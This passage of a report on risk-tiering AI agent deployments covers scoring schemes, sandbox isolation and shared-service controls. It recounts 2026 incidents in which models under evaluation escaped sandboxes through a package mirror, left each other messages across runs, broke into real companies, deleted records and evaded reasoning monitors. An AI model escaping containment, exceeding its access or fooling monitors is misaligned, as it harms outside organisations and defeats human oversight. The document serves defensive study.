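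That relies heavily on reviewers. IMDA warns that asking people to approve agents' actions continuously can lead to alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. If the approver stops reading the requests, the deployment can do as much harm as one with no approver, but its score stays low.

The tool count also covers only the tools the organisation has registered, so the payment token that version 2 might find in an old ticket adds nothing to $T$. Whoever assigns $I$ would have to know about the token and raise the impact rating.

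### Testing the cap on tool risk

Narayanan and Nagaraj cap $T$ to avoid what they call the dominance problem. In a simple sum, an agent with enough tools gets a high score even if none of them can do harm. Their example is a document indexer with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data. Adding its raw tool score of 30 to the product of impact and autonomy gives 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades. Under their formula, the indexer scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier.

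This is a real problem, but the cap does not solve it in this example. Without the cap, the indexer would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2, which is also in the lowest tier, because the 0.4 weight already keeps the score low enough. The cap would start to matter at 70 tools.

They also claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never lift an agent's tier. Their proof is that tools can add at most 8 points, which is less than the 15.2 needed for the middle tier. This holds for an agent that starts near zero, but most agents start higher. Version 2 gets 7.2 points from impact and autonomy. If its connectors grow from twenty read-only tools to forty, with no change in its privileges, $T$ reaches 20 and the total reaches exactly 15.2, which puts it in the middle tier.

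The same thing can happen at the upper cut-off. A "capital reporter" agent in their example inventory scores 29, which puts it in the highest tier. With a tool score of 11 instead of 12.5, it would score 28.4 and drop to the middle tier.

The cap causes the opposite problem for version 3. Four payment tools are enough to reach the cap of 20, which gives version 3 a score of 27.2. That is below 28.5, so no number of payment tools can put it in the highest tier. This happens because the cap treats dangerous and harmless tools alike. Capping only read-only tools would deal with the dominance problem and still count every payment tool.

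### Adding hard gates

A hard gate sets a minimum tier for any deployment with a particular attribute, whatever its score. The organisation compares the tier from the score with the minimum from each gate that applies, and uses the highest. A gate on releasing payments moves version 3 from the middle tier to the highest. Its score is still 24, but nobody has to settle whether its impact is 8 or 10 to decide its tier.

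A second gate could put every deployment with live data in at least the middle tier, which would correct the result for version 2. The schemes then compare like this:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj's score | Lowest | Lowest | Middle |
| The same score with both gates | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| ARC | Highest | Middle or highest | Highest |
| Stanford, if the highest match wins | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

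ARC comes close to having a gate on every dimension, and its crowded top tier is a reason to use only a few gates. Good candidates are irreversible actions and actions that give the agent more power. Stanford includes irreversible actions in its high-risk criteria, and Dayos doesn't let its agent make security or permission changes. Autonomy is a poor gate on its own, as version 1 shows, because it affects how likely a mistake is, not how much harm the mistake can do. "Autonomous in a live system of record" would be a better condition.

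Gates should also cover access that only the trace reveals, such as version 2's use of the payment token. They also need precise wording. A company might not want the highest tier for an agent that can refund a five-dollar delivery charge, so it could set the gate at a certain amount. The payment system then has to enforce that limit, which should apply to the daily total as well as each payment, or the agent could send a large sum in small payments.

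If the gates are well chosen, the tier depends less on the score. The score can still rank deployments within a tier, which helps when there are more of them than reviewers can handle, and it can raise the tier of a deployment that has several moderate problems but no severe one. Neither use justifies much confidence in small differences between scores.

### Validation and agreement between raters

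None of the newer schemes comes with a study of whether different people give the same deployment the same tier. There is also no evidence that deployments in a higher tier go on to cause more harm.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may interpret the dimensions differently. One of their seven illustrative profiles shows how easily this happens. They describe transaction agents as able to execute payments and purchases, and their scale gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, but they rate these agents' authority as 1, the rating for agents that only read or advise. This puts transaction agents in the middle tier instead of the highest, where a 3 would have put them.

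Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents. They tested how a failure in one agent blocks the agents that depend on it, and whether their monitoring could detect artificial changes in an agent's reasoning. The impact and autonomy ratings were inputs to the simulation, so it could not test whether they were right. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the cap of 20 as a design choice that a real institution would need to calibrate. They require the business owner to assign the impact rating and a senior risk officer to countersign it, which gives the officer a chance to object. But a countersignature is weaker evidence than a second rating, because the officer has already seen the first one.

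Muhammad and colleagues varied their inputs slightly over many simulated runs and found that the scores stayed close to the originals. This test only measures how sensitive the formula is to small changes, so the scores would look just as stable if the original ratings were wrong. Some of their results also conflict with the formula. They report that lowering the residual risk rating from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one vulnerability's score by 0.02 to 0.03, but with a weight of 0.15, that change should lower the score by 0.0075.

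Stanford reports no validation, and IMDA's framework is based on company feedback and case studies. FIPS 199 has a much longer record of use in the US government, which shows that agencies can apply a highest-attribute rule at scale. That record is weaker evidence that they apply it consistently, since NIST tells agencies to apply the definitions in their own context. As Knox Systems notes, the same type of information can receive different ratings at two agencies.

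An organisation can easily test agreement itself by having two people independently rate the same twenty deployments from their inventory entries. They should compare their ratings of each attribute as well as the tiers, because under a highest-attribute rule they can rate the attributes quite differently and still reach the same tier.

The team should also allow for agreement by chance, which is high when most deployments share a tier. If two raters assigned tiers at random in the proportions of ARC's examples, four highest to three middle, they would still agree about 51% of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

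$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the raters agree on 15 of 20 deployments (75%) and 51% agreement is expected by chance, kappa is only about 0.49. The five disagreements are the most useful result because they can reveal unclear definitions. For version 2, one rater might decide that a daily log review lets a person intervene, which is a 2 for autonomy in ARC, while the other decides that it is not real-time oversight, which is a 3. In that case, the definition of oversight needs rewriting before anyone uses the tier to choose controls.

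## Isolated non-production use

The lowest tier has light controls because a deployment in it should not be able to harm anyone outside the test. This holds only while the deployment cannot reach live systems, which depends on settings that people can get wrong. In 2026, four large AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems from environments that staff believed were isolated.

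### Layers of isolation

The first step in isolating version 1 of the invoice agent, which reads invented invoices, is to run it in a separate cloud account with no permissions in the company's live one, under an identity that no live system accepts. A leaked key then gives access to nothing valuable. Each run should also have its own key. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same credential for a shared package service, and agents in supposedly separate runs used it to leave each other messages. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on its in-house attack team's tests of AI agents, advises keeping lasting secrets out of the agent's environment. Any credential a task needs should be short-lived and narrow in scope.

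An isolated agent usually still needs a connection to its model. A model service is a live system, so a strict definition of isolation would rule out any test that does not run the model locally. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out rules for outside evaluators that allow only this connection and keep its key outside the environment. A small relay outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent can use the model but cannot copy the key.

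Test data should be invented where possible, because masked data can still identify someone. Masked data consists of real records with names, account numbers and other identifying details replaced. A masked invoice for an unusual amount on a known date may point to a single supplier. Invented data protects the organisation's own records, but not outsiders whose systems the agent can reach. After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that advanced agents can be a substantial threat even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive.

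A network that denies egress (outbound traffic or data) by default blocks every destination except those on a short list, which the agent must not be able to edit. NVIDIA's testers found that such limits slowed them down because they had to work through the agent instead of connecting directly to its machine. But they still persuaded agents to reveal credentials in chat replies, which the network allowed.

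Every entry on the list is a possible way out of the environment. Coding agents often need to install software packages, so companies run an internal mirror, a server that fetches packages from the internet and passes them on. Because the mirror is connected to the internet, a flaw in it can give an otherwise offline agent internet access. Version 1 doesn't need a mirror if the team installs everything before sealing the environment.

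The agent's code also needs separating from the machine it runs on. A container shares the core of its host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, which leaves fewer shared parts to attack. Either can fail. On 9 July 2026, two OpenAI agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it got out through a package mirror, which was an approved service.

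All of these settings drift over time, such as when an engineer opens a connection to debug a failed test and forgets to close it, or when an update adds a feature to the mirror. The last layer is therefore a check before every run that the boundary still holds. If the check fails, the run does not start.

### What isolation permits

As long as the isolation holds, an agent's mistakes do little harm, so a team can drop the controls meant to prevent harmful ones. Nobody has to approve the agent's actions. The team can give it a command line and permission to delete every file, feed it invoices with hidden instructions, and leave it running overnight. The organisation learns how the agent fails before the failures matter. If the lowest tier were slow to use, some teams would test on live systems instead.

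Some controls have to stay:

- The deployment needs a named owner, because somebody has to act when an alert arrives.
- Only authorised people should be able to instruct the agent. NVIDIA found missing access control to be the most common failure in the agents it tested.
- The logs should go somewhere the agent cannot write.
- The team needs a way to stop every run at once. OpenAI is developing company-wide tools for this after its breach.
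- The model account needs a spending limit, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without touching anything else.

Results also leave the sandbox. If somebody copies a script written by version 1 into version 3, they also copy any fault in it, so the script needs the same review as code from any other untrusted author.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install packages through an internal mirror running software called Artifactory. On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

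The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

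OpenAI had several earlier signs that the boundary was weak:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of disallowed internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about.
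- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents were on the internet again the next day, through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some of the warnings could have led it to respond earlier. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June comes only from OpenAI.

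The June alert was correct, but the responders then made the wrong decision. They were probably not surprised to see signs of hacking in a hacking test. An organisation that runs such tests needs to decide in advance which events stop a run, whatever its purpose. Any activity outside the sandbox would be a sensible trigger.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after a further alert, and stopped the evaluation. OpenAI's new design requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. The company is also restricting or replacing shared services that could be used to bypass these controls, and is building tools that use its own models to test the boundary regularly.

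### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

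The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

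Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

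| Model | What it reached | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Third parties' systems | It tried to abort the task, could not, and went on to break in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's production database; it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | No; it maintained that it was in a simulation |
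| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models appeared to believe that everything they found was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The later explanation reflects worse on the models, but Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

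Meta's case had the same cause. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, and that the model hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, citing an unnamed source, that it changed the company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident in early August. A model with open internet access needs neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack to cause such an incident, and Meta said that neither had occurred, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

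Google's Gemini entered protected systems at three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. Anderson Morris, in *Google's AI model Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the exercise concerned fictional companies and that Irregular had accidentally connected it to the internet. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model treated the sites as within the scope of its test and stopped in all three cases. Google made sure the companies knew, and Irregular changed its testing processes.

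Google confirmed the incident publicly only in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company saw no need to announce it because its safety checks had worked as intended. That reading is generous because Gemini had already entered the systems when it stopped, so stopping limited the damage only after the boundary had failed.

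OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario with such a name, which its staff had failed to match to the real domain. That explanation fits OpenAI's case and the one involving Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open connection was the more general fault. Irregular also says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Outsiders cannot check that rate because Irregular did not say how many incidents there were, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking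 postmortem* points out.

Even if the rate is right, it is not very reassuring, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release and a partial review can easily miss rare events. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 10% sample would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six of the runs Anthropic first found.

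ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* classifies OpenAI's breach as a containment failure and Anthropic's incidents as a configuration failure. The two need different fixes, because a stronger virtual machine would not close a connection that somebody left open, and a careful review of the settings would not have revealed an unknown flaw in Artifactory.

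### Tests with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation. The incident is evidence of how a model without its cyber safeguards can behave when it has a live connection.

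Some tests need a live internet connection. Irregular argues that without one, some scenarios no longer resemble real attacks, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic's rules allow live connections as an exception. For models it has not yet released, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether a run that leaves its declared scope can be reliably detected and halted. A test with a live connection belongs in a higher tier from the start.

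### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic's post of 31 August covers repairs from two periods, and much of the heaviest work came before the July disclosures. Anthropic had been producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including misconfiguration, broken tasks and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended), and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

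Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged environments had a weak boundary, so the 10% is not a rate of containment failures. It shows how many faults can build up in environments that already have automated monitoring. Some faults persisted after detection because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives.

That same spring, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and tightened the isolation of its workloads. It acknowledges that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The July incidents happened in testing that this work had not covered.

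After July, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also built a classifier, a program that labels each action, to detect when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal evaluations found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

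Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
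3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. Tell the model what is in and out of scope. The prompt should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and make no claim about whether a connection exists.
5. Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model leaves the scope.

OpenAI's data supports the rule about solutions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but either way, agents that could not finish a task by the intended route looked for another.

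The evidence on monitoring is mixed. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's behaviour because they wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that gets its information about the connection from the network would avoid that mistake. Anthropic also already knew about the incidents it tested, and new ones are harder to catch.

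### Checking the boundary before a run

Staff treated all of the environments in these breaches as isolated, and none of them checked closely enough to learn otherwise. Isolation is a property that somebody has to test, and the label "test" on an environment is no evidence of it. The inventory script described earlier, which tries connections and credentials from the agent's runtime, can do much of this work if it runs automatically before each start. For version 1, the check would have these steps:

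1. Request a public website, the live document store and the payment system. All three should fail. Then request an address that should answer, because a broken script can look like a sealed network.
2. Ask each permitted service to fetch something from outside. If it does, the agent may be able to make it do the same.
3. List every credential the runtime can read, and confirm that live systems reject it.
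4. Look up every invented company name and web address in the test data. Irregular recommends repeating this before each run, because people register new domains all the time.
5. Save the results with the run's logs. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts from runs that had internet access, and a saved result for each run would have identified them.

If any step fails, the deployment is not in the isolated setting, and its tier should depend on what it can actually reach.

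Watching the agent cannot replace a scripted check for open connections. A script finds an open connection on its first attempt, but a team would need roughly 30,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that an agent leaves an open sandbox less than once in 10,000 runs.

The script tests only the routes its author thought of, so a pass is strong evidence against a simple misconfiguration but weak evidence against an undiscovered flaw. It would have caught the open connection at Irregular, but probably not the unknown flaws in Artifactory. Finding those takes an attacker, which is why Anthropic wants the model itself to try to escape first.

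### How far ordinary business sandboxes differ

A company that tests an invoice agent could argue that none of this applies to it. The models in these incidents ran without their usual safeguards and had instructions to hack something. In Anthropic's four cases, each run also lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Version 1 reads made-up invoices and uses a commercial model with its safeguards on.

The companies' tests partly support this. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product, and in preliminary experiments the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies have an interest in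 that conclusion, but it is plausible that agents attack less when nobody has told them to attack anything.

The trouble began with ordinary office work, before any hacking test. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access, and after working on the problem for a long time, it tried unsuccessfully to break through Artifactory to get them. The agent lacked commercial safeguards, but missing files are common in business tests. Version 1 could run into the same problem if an invented invoice refers to an attachment that nobody created.

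Attackers also threaten business sandboxes. NVIDIA tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, and when it could exploit one, it usually found the same faults: anyone could instruct the agent, the agent could run arbitrary code, the network let traffic out, or secrets were stored in plain text. Manipulation routinely defeated safety instructions and second models that judged the agent's actions. Access control, hardened sandboxes, limits on outbound traffic and keeping secrets out of reach worked much better. NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or exploited, so its findings show which faults recur but not how common they are. It also makes one of the sandboxes it recommends.

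Separate business agents can also be connected by shared channels, as OpenAI's separate training runs were. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares OpenAI's package mirror to email, Slack and shared documents, and its training runs to separately deployed personal agents. Green thinks personal agents connected by these channels provide exactly the ingredients for a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next. Two business agents in separate sandboxes are not isolated from each other if both can write to the same folder.

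The reply is therefore right about how often an agent will try to get out, which should affect how much a company spends on monitoring and escape tests, but not about whether the connection is open, which is a separate matter. An agent that reads invented invoices does not need a supervised escape attempt before each run, while one that writes and runs its own code overnight may well need one, especially with a more capable model. Both need the connection check, which a script can finish in minutes.

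## Shared services

Many business agents cannot run in a sealed environment because their work depends on live data. Version 2 of the invoice agent is one of them, and it belongs in the middle tier even though it only reads data.

People who run an agent on their own files usually notice its mistakes because the mistakes affect them. On a shared service, the harm can fall on a colleague who has never used the agent and doesn't know why a search is slow or a figure is wrong. One task can also affect another person's task weeks later through credentials and memory. Agents may accept each other's outputs without checking them, so an error can spread beyond what the original agent had permission to access.

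### Shared credentials

Teams sometimes give several agents the same key because it saves time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents or never change. Whoever steals a shared key can do anything any of the agents could do. The logs show one name for all the agents, and the organisation cannot revoke the key without stopping every agent that uses it.

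An agent that holds many users' credentials can use the wrong person's even without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this in a simulated world of apps with 99 users. The agents had a shared memory of 763 past logins. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the memory search returned another user's login, but the agents rarely used it. An agent built on DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. Zero in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, which would mean many wrong logins on a busy service.

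So and colleagues then made the mistake easier. They removed the user's own login for one app and put a single login belonging to somebody else in its place, worded as the user's own record. All seven models they tested used it, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. They express the risk as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(E) \times P(B \mid E) \times P(S \mid B)$$

$E$ means that another user's credential reaches the agent, $B$ that the agent uses it, and $S$ that the other user's account changes. In the stress test, $E$ was certain. The DeepSeek agent used the credential in 31 of 35 runs and changed the account in 10 of those 31, so the probability of harm was 1 × 0.89 × 0.32, or about 29%.

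Each factor responds to a different control. Naming the owner beside each login lowers the second factor. In 305 paired runs with otherwise identical notes, it cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials did much less. One model still misused the login in 25 of 35 runs, down from 31. Labels fail when they are wrong. Only separate memory for each user brought the first factor to zero.

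Removing write access reduces the third factor to zero but does not make an agent safe. $S$ counts changes to an account, so reading a stranger's mailbox adds nothing to it. Ordinary testing can also miss the problem. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check of its task while using another user's access. One agent bought the correct earbuds but charged them to another person's saved card.

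### Shared memory and documents

Memory can also spread information that was correct for the user who supplied it but is wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a patient database. One user asks for a count of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent saves the explanation. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets 2 instead of the correct answer, 0, with no reason to suspect an error.

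Yang and colleagues found that harmless interactions like this changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. They designed the conventions by hand to cause errors if reused, paired them with related questions, and used one older model, GPT-4o, so those rates do not show how often this happens in practice. Their test of a defence is more useful. They had a model rewrite each interaction before saving it, to remove anything specific to one user. That cut the rate from 57% to 6% where the memory was a chat history, but only from 71% to 33% on one hospital database, where the memory also held program code. A rounding rule is harder to find and remove from code than from a conversation.

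A shared memory can leak secrets as well as spread errors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a common "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first scientist's unpublished work.

Models can't reliably judge what they may repeat. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests models on 265 workplace scenarios, with each fact labelled by whether the task needs it and who may see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent needs to know that somebody is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Even the best models failed to filter such details reliably. Giving each user a separate agent and separate data cut violations significantly, largely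 because the agents shared less information of any kind, and they also became less useful. Adding memory increased leaks between users.

People do not fully agree on these judgements either. Human reviewers agreed with 80.6% of the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact. An organisation therefore needs to decide who may see what before it deploys the agent, and enforce that decision in the document store.

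### Overloaded services

An agent with permission to read can still disable the system it reads from. Oso's *You can't secure what you can't categorize* reports an anecdote from an engineering executive at a large gaming company. The company had an agent that investigated faults and could query the internal monitoring system. It worked well for weeks. Then, while investigating a difficult problem, it sent so many queries that the monitoring system went down, and the company shut the agent off. The agent's permission was appropriate, but nothing limited how often the agent could use it. Oso sells permissions software, does not name the company and gives no figures, so the story shows only that this failure is plausible.

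Overload can also cause wrong answers. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some requests fail, the agents make up the missing results, and other agents accept them as true.

A rate limit breaks this chain early, but it has to cover all the agents together. Suppose the ticket system can handle 600 searches a minute and staff use up to 450. Limiting version 2 to 100 leaves 50 to spare. If two more teams deploy agents with the same limit, demand could reach 750 even though every agent stays within its own limit.

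### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* explains that users there could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics alongside the company's billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

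The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. Adding exceptions to the rules for opening a file did not help. His last version needed fourteen logical operators, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. His solution was to make users hand over a permission together with the file name, which a user without permission for the billing file cannot do.

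An agent can act with its own permissions or with those of its user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If the calendar service receives the asker's identity with each request, it can refuse to show anyone else's meetings, however persuasively someone words the question.

### The procurement agent, step by step

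The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these failures. They list their recommended controls separately from the scenario, but the two match up well:

| What happens | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|
| The organisation gives one agent broad access to finance, email and contracts | Separate agents for separate functions, each with the narrowest access it needs |
| It reviews the permissions only at launch | A central service that checks authorisation on every request |
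| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs | Checks of critical facts against other sources, such as the original purchase order |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow | A list of approved tools and versions that staff verify regularly |
| The attacker uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments | Human approval, and a credential that exists only for that action |
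| The audit logs look legitimate | Logs that record the tool and the original requester, stored where agents cannot write |

Some of these controls can fail to stop this attack. A check on every request still approves the attacker's payment if it verifies only that the procurement agent may make payments. It also has to verify who originally requested the payment. The agencies also recommend that agents prove their identity to each other cryptographically. That stops an impostor, but here the messages come from the real procurement agent, which the attacker is manipulating.

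Narrow access and human approval are the strongest controls because they work even if the attacker fully controls the agent. The agent is in the highest tier because it can make payments, but the attack begins with a tool that a reviewer would probably have put in a lower tier. A tool used by a privileged agent therefore needs the same scrutiny as the agent, unless the tool cannot gain access to the agent's privileges.

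### An agent that asked another agent

Clinton (2026), deputy head of security at Anthropic, describes a harmless case from the company in *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs. The guide assesses an agent with four questions: what untrusted content it takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and whether staff can see what it does. Anthropic applied them to an agent that helps staff respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. Clinton rates its untrusted content as "none" because the logs and Slack messages are internal. This rating is a little generous, since logs often record text from outsiders, such as the web addresses they requested.

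In November 2025, Anthropic gave the agent a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

The incident agent's permission to post in Slack, which had looked minor, also gave it indirect access to the company's code because the coding agent took instructions there. That edge belongs in the reach graph. The human review worked because it applied to every change the coding agent proposed, whoever had asked for it. A review of only the incident agent's own listed actions would have missed the request.

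### Controls for the middle tier

A deployment in the middle tier needs five controls that a sealed test can mostly do without:

- Each agent has its own identity and keys, so that the organisation can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.
- The agent can retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to see. The system that holds the data enforces this, not the agent.
- Tenant separation keeps the data, memory and credentials of different customers or departments apart. Microsoft's *Define Isolation Requirements for Agent Infrastructure* extends this to the document collections that agents search.
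- Rate limits apply to each agent and to all agents together.
- Logs attribute each action to both an agent and a person, in a store that the agent cannot change.

The first two controls can conflict. Clinton prefers agents to be either service accounts that do one job or tools that a person operates directly. He warns that when an agent falls between the two and uses a person's identity in systems the person is not watching, nobody is clearly accountable. An agent that borrows the user's login has this problem, because nobody can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. It is better for each request to carry both identities and for the data system to require that both have permission.

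### Google Cloud's tenants and Anthropic's channels

A reference design from Google Cloud gives each business unit a separate project with its own agent, data and permissions. In its example, a retailer's electronics and home goods divisions have separate customer service agents. A policy outside the agent limits which resources it can reach, so an attacker who takes over the electronics agent cannot open the home goods division's data. Inside each project, the agent also checks the user's permissions before it retrieves anything.

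Some systems, such as expenses and human resources, serve every division. For these, Google suggests a shared tool server that receives the user's identity and enforces that user's rights. This saves work but reconnects the compartments, so their separation is only as reliable as the identity check. Divisions can also share a model endpoint, which costs less than separate endpoints with their own quotas but needs a limit for each division so that one cannot use up the others' capacity.

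Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes a product that puts Claude in a team's chat channels, with its own accounts and with permissions that administrators set for each channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity shared across public channels. Anthropic argues that having an agent act as the user fails when several people direct it, or when it keeps working after they have logged off.

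A channel member who cannot open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. This is a deliberate use of the confused deputy pattern, which Anthropic calls unusual but necessary. Administrators can reduce the risk by giving the channel access only to what its least-privileged member may see. Anthropic also plans to check the requesting user's own permissions, but that would not be enough, because everyone in the channel can read the answer. If a finance director asks about salaries, an intern in the same channel sees the reply. The least-privileged member is therefore the right standard, and somebody has to reapply it whenever a member joins.

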